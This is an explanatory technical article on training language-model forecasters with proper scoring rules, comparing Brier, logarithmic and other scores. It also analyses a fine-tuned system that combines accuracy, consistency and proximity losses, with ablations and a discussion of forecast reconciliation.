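| Score used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
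| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score and calibration of the five, although it wrote the longest answers. The weight function may explain this. Reporting 0.55 when the belief is 0.5 adds about 0.004 to the expected loss, but reporting 0.10 when the belief is 0.05 adds only about 0.0000013. Honesty is the unique optimum in both cases, but in the second the incentive is almost too small to affect a short training run. Only 28.5% of the held-out events happened, so accuracy at low probabilities mattered.

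The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because each score had only one training run. Turtel and colleagues later trained three models on the logarithmic score and three on the Brier score. The models trained on the logarithmic score, which had come second in the first comparison, now came first, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662. The individual results overlapped, ranging from 0.1638 to 0.1670 for the logarithmic score and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 for the Brier score.

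A statistical model of the errors showed a more stable difference between the two groups. It divides changes in the Brier score into *bias* (a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low), *information* (how well the forecasts reflect evidence about the outcome), and *noise* (variation unrelated to the outcome). The models trained on the Brier score made better use of information, while those trained on the logarithmic score had less bias and noise. Two forecasters with nearly the same overall score can therefore be useful in different ways. For example, averaging several forecasts removes some noise but does not add information they all lack.

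## A trained system that combines accuracy, consistency and closeness to a reference

Turtel and colleagues trained each forecaster on a single score. Yuan and colleagues combined the Brier score, a consistency penalty and a reference penalty in one loss. In this loss, the consistency penalty can spread the reference penalty's distortion from one question to another.

### From one question to a cluster

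The system starts with a forecast from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which searches the web and gives a probability together with its reasoning, the arguments on each side and the main uncertainties. Yuan and colleagues call this the *upstream* forecast. To keep the answer from leaking in, the search returns only pages dated before the question's release and excludes prediction markets.

The system then generates related questions of three kinds. If the original question is whether candidate X will win by at least one point, its *complement* is whether X will fail to do so. A *partition* adds alternatives so that exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. A *nested* chain contains stricter or looser versions of the question, such as whether X will win by at least five points. The original and its generated questions form a cluster. Clusters in the test set contain 7.23 questions on average. GPT-5.1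 forecasts each question separately.

A second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, revises the forecasts. Alibaba Cloud describes it as an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It reads the questions in the cluster with their upstream forecasts and reasoning, and answers "yes" or "no" about each event. The revised forecast is the probability the model gives "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". Because this number is a smooth function of the model's weights, Yuan and colleagues could train on the loss by ordinary gradient descent, without sampling answers as in reinforcement learning.

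### The three loss terms

Write q for the revised forecast, r for the upstream forecast and w for the outcome. The loss is

0.33 × the average of (q − w)² over scored questions
+ 0.34 × the average of (q − r)² over all questions
+ 0.33 × the average violation over all relations.

| Term | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.33 | Original questions, whose outcomes are known |
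| Proximity to the upstream forecast | 0.34 | Original and generated questions |
| Consistency | 0.33 | Complements, partitions and nested chains |

For an event and its complement, the violation is (q₁ + q₂ − 1)², and for a partition it is the squared difference between the sum of the answers and 1. For a nested chain, the program compares each event with the next broader one, takes any excess of the narrower event's probability over the broader one's, and averages these excesses along the chain. Yuan and colleagues multiply the nested violation by 5. Unlike the two squared violations, the nested violation has a kink where the order becomes correct.

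The consistency term is zero at the true probabilities if the generated relations hold, but the proximity term is zero there only if the upstream forecasts were already right.

Yuan and colleagues used a language model to check the generated relations. It rejected 1 of 1,581 complements, 25 of 1,587 nested chains and 35 of 404 partitions in the test set. They then reviewed 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no errors. If a fraction e of the approved groups were wrong, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − e)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% at e = 5.82%, which is their upper confidence bound for each kind of relation. Pooling all 150 groups gives a bound of 1.98%.

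The pooled figure weights the three kinds equally, but only about a tenth of the approved groups are partitions. Partitions also had by far the highest rejection rate, unsurprisingly, since a list of alternatives can easily omit one. The bound of 5.82% is more informative for them, and it would allow up to about 21 faulty groups among the 369 approved partitions. The audit covered test questions, but false relations distort the model during training, so the result applies to training only if false relations are equally rare in the training questions.

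### The pull on a scored question

A scored answer should move much less than halfway from the model's belief toward the upstream forecast, because the two terms average over different numbers of questions. Their weights of 0.33 and 0.34 alone would put it about halfway.

Take a batch of m clusters, each with one scored question and 7.23 questions in total. The Brier term divides by m and the proximity term by 7.23m. Multiplying the whole loss by m leaves these terms for one scored question with belief p:

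0.33(q − p)² + (0.34/7.23)(q − r)².

The second coefficient is about 0.047. Dividing by 0.33 gives the Brier score plus a reference penalty with

λ = 0.34/(0.33 × 7.23) ≈ 0.1425.

If the consistency term is slack, meaning that it exerts no force on this answer, the best report lies λ/(1 + λ) of the way to the upstream forecast, or about 12%. With a belief of 0.30 and an upstream forecast of 0.50, the model does best by reporting

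0.30 + 0.125 × 0.20 ≈ 0.325.

This is an approximation, because the mean cluster size comes from the test set and the pull varies between batches. Yuan and colleagues aimed for 16 questions per batch, so a typical batch holds about two complete clusters. The pull is about 17% if those clusters average five questions and about 10% if they average nine.

The upstream forecast is in the prompt, so the model can move its answer in the direction that lowers the penalty. Yuan and colleagues also computed the three-term loss on validation questions every 20 steps and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss, so the proximity term affected this choice as well as the training.

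### How the distortion spreads

The consistency term usually changes the answers when the generated question is the complement of the original. A generated question has no Brier term, so without the consistency term its best answer is the upstream forecast. Suppose the upstream forecasts are 0.50 for an event and 0.50 for its complement, and the model's belief in the event is 0.30. The Brier and proximity terms alone give answers of 0.325 and 0.50, which sum to 0.825, so the consistency term pushes both answers up.

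To see how far, one needs the weight on the complement relation. The test set has 3,511 approved relations in 1,587 clusters, or about 2.21 per cluster, so each complement violation has a weight of about 0.33/2.21 = 0.149. Write x for the answer about the event and y for the answer about the complement. Ignoring the other relations, the model minimizes

0.33(x − 0.30)² + 0.047(x − 0.50)² + 0.047(y − 0.50)² + 0.149(x + y − 1)².

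For any given x, the best y balances the last two terms. Substituting it turns them into a single penalty on x,

[0.047 × 0.149/(0.047 + 0.149)] × (x − 0.50)² ≈ 0.036(x − 0.50)².

The upstream forecast for the complement therefore acts as a second reference for the event. The total weight pulling x toward 0.50 rises from 0.047 to 0.083, and the best answer moves to about 0.34.

| Terms in the loss | Event | Complement | Pull on the event |
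|---|---|---|---|
| Brier and proximity | 0.325 | 0.500 | 12% |
| All three, at the weights above | 0.340 | 0.622 | 20% |
| All three, with consistency enforced exactly | 0.344 | 0.656 | 22% |

The distortion can affect a scored question even if the upstream forecast for that question is right. Suppose the upstream forecasts are a correct 0.30 for the event and an incorrect 0.50 for its complement. The proximity term doesn't pull the event's answer away from 0.30, but the consistency term raises it to about 0.317 because the complement's forecast is too low.

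Each additional generated question adds another reference. If every question in a cluster restated the original or its complement, and the model made all the answers agree exactly, the proximity term would apply to the scored answer at full weight. With consistent upstream forecasts, the pull toward the reference would be 0.34/(0.33 + 0.34), or 51%.

Nested questions don't affect each other while their answers are in the right order, but once the order would break, the pull toward the upstream forecast on one question also moves the answer to the other. Suppose the scored question asks about a win by at least one point, again with a belief of 0.30 and an upstream forecast of 0.50. The unscored question, about a five-point win, has an upstream forecast of 0.40. Without the consistency term the answers would be 0.325 and 0.40, which is impossible because a five-point win is also a win by at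 least one point. In a chain of five questions, the kinked penalty is steep enough to remove this violation, and both answers settle at about 0.333.

The consistency term also carries information from outcomes in the opposite direction, from the scored answer to its complement. In the table, the complement's answer rises from 0.50 to 0.622, much closer to the honest 0.70. The scored answer gets slightly worse, but the total squared error of the two answers, measured against the model's beliefs, falls from about 0.041 to 0.008. Yuan and colleagues observed a gain of this kind on complement questions, which the training loss never scored. The Brier score on those questions fell 20%, from 0.1765 to 0.1411.

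The proximity term is still useful because it breaks the ties that the other two terms leave among answers to unscored questions. Yuan and colleagues could have applied it only to the generated questions. At the same weight per question, this would reduce the pull in the complement example from 20% to about 10%. The rest would remain because the consistency term would still carry the pull on the generated questions over to the scored ones.

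Another possible remedy is to score more questions. The outcome of an event always determines the outcome of its complement. In a partition of three or more alternatives, however, one event's outcome determines the others only if that event happens, in which case none of the others do. A developer who scored the other alternatives only in those cases would teach the model to give them a probability of zero. To score them properly, the developer would have to look up their outcomes whether or not the original event happened.

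### Accuracy and consistency on the test set

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 1,587 questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question. Of the test questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and stock prices. The averages weight the two groups equally, so each market question counts about 5.5 times as much as a dataset question. The table averages three training runs.

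| Measure | Upstream forecasts | Revised forecasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Complements, squared violation | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −89% |
| Partitions, squared violation | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90% |
| Nested chains, average violation | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −83% |

A 90% fall in a squared violation means the gap itself shrank by about two-thirds. The root-mean-square gap fell from 22 to 7 percentage points for complements and from 47 to 15 for partitions. Despite these large improvements, the probabilities in a typical partition still do not sum to one. The Brier score improved by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions.

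Yuan and colleagues compared the system with five simpler methods. One averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question, and another replaced each cluster's answers with the nearest consistent set. A third had GPT-5.1 revise the cluster to satisfy the stated relations. The other two adjusted the numbers without using the relations. One shrank them toward the cluster's average, and the other moved them toward 0 and 1.

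| Method | Brier score | Complements | Partitions | Nested chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Shrinking toward the cluster average | −0.9% | −15% | −1% | −24% |
| Moving toward 0 and 1 | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 revising the cluster | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

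No other method matches the trained system on both accuracy and consistency. But on accuracy alone, its advantage over the average of ten forecasts is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). That average is the most relevant competitor for someone who wants only accurate answers, since the trained system also needs about seven upstream forecasts for each original question. Shrinking toward the cluster average is a weak competitor by design, because a cluster contains both an event and its complement, and shrinking would pull a sensible pair such as 0.9 and 0.1 toward the same middle value.

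The significance tests may also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. Yuan and colleagues resampled the clusters as if they were independent, but the test set includes several resolution dates for some dataset questions. A model that misjudges a stock's price on one date will probably misjudge it on nearby dates too.

### Which parts of the system improve accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also ran four *ablations*, versions of the system with one component removed or replaced.

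| Version | Brier score | Complements | Partitions | Nested chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.32% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| No consistency term | −9.69% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| No upstream reasoning | −2.67% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the fine-tuned model | −5.83% | −22% | −19% | −2% |

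The consistency term made the system's answers more consistent without detectably changing their accuracy. The version without the term had a slightly better Brier score, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 70% of the time (p = 0.70). The violations remaining in the version without the term were three to four times as large as the full system's. Violations still fell by a third to two-thirds without the term, much as Chandak and colleagues' forecaster became more consistent from training on outcomes alone.

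This ablation changes more than the consistency term. Yuan and colleagues moved that term's weight to the Brier score, raising the Brier weight from 0.33 to 0.66, and kept the proximity weight at 0.34. For a scored question, λ therefore halves to about 0.071, and the pull toward the upstream forecast falls from 12% to about 7%. The extra pull through related questions also disappears. A small gain in accuracy from the weaker pull could therefore offset a small loss from removing the consistency term, and the comparison could not separate the two.

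None of the retrained versions drops the proximity term. The version with GPT-5.1 has no training loss, but it also uses a different model, so it doesn't isolate the term's effect. The experiments therefore don't show whether the proximity term helps or harms.

A rough calculation suggests that the distortion does little harm. Let D be the amount by which the upstream Brier score exceeds the best score attainable from the information in the prompt. If the trained model's forecast lies a fraction f of the way from the best forecast to the upstream one, its excess is f²D and its improvement is (1 − f²)D. The observed improvement was 0.0141. With f = 0.2, as in the complement example, D is about 0.0147 and the distortion adds about 0.0006 to the Brier score, or 0.4% of the upstream score. The full system's three runs ranged from 0.1369 to 0.1385, so a difference of 0.0006 would be hard to detect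 with so few runs. The calculation assumes that training reached the optimum, which no real run does exactly, and ignores any benefit of the proximity term in limiting overfitting.

Removing the upstream reasoning reduced accuracy far more. The model still saw every question and number, and it made the answers almost as consistent as the full system did. But its Brier score improved by only 2.67%, about the same as under projection. The model can detect that two forecasts conflict from the numbers alone, but the reasoning can help it judge which one rests on better evidence.

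Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning, related questions and the consistency objective are all necessary for improving both accuracy and consistency. The results support this for the two goals together, but replacing the related questions with ten forecasts of the original question did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.78). Most of the accuracy gain may come from training on outcomes with several pieces of reasoning to compare.

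### Why projection can harm the question that counts

Yuan and colleagues illustrate their warning about projection with two nested election questions. The original forecasts are 0.40 for a win by at least one point and 0.50 for a win by at least five. Projection moves both to 0.45, the nearest consistent answers. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and projection made it wrong.

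| Question | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Win by at least one point | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Win by at least five points | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.025 |

The total squared error falls, as projection guarantees for the cluster as a whole. Projection would lower the expected squared error by 0.0075 if a benchmark picked one of these two questions at random, but would raise it if the benchmark always scored the first.

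Business forecasters face the same issue when, for example, their regional sales forecasts must add up to the national one. They call the adjustment *reconciliation*. In *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) trace the guarantee for linear equations like this one to Pythagoras's theorem, which implies that the total squared error falls by exactly the squared size of the adjustment. The election example has an inequality instead of an equation, and its total squared error falls by 0.015, which is more than the squared adjustment of 0.005.

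Nespoli and colleagues extend the guarantee to curved constraints, but only when the surface bends away from the forecast. The rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) gives a saddle-shaped surface, which bends both ways. For such surfaces, they estimate how likely projection is to help. All of Yuan and colleagues' relations are linear, so the full guarantee applies to their clusters.

Their test results also show how projection can shift error between questions. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the complements than on the originals, with Brier scores of 0.1765 and 0.1517. If one projected only each original and its complement, the new forecast for the event would be the average of the two forecasts that they imply. The Brier loss of an average is the average of the two losses minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, which here gives

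(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.152.

The complements would improve a great deal, and the originals would stay about the same or get slightly worse. Projecting onto all the relations lowered the Brier score on the originals by 2.8%, so most of that gain probably came from the partitions and nested chains. In this test, projection improved average accuracy on the scored questions, but much less than a model that could use the reasoning to choose which forecast to change.
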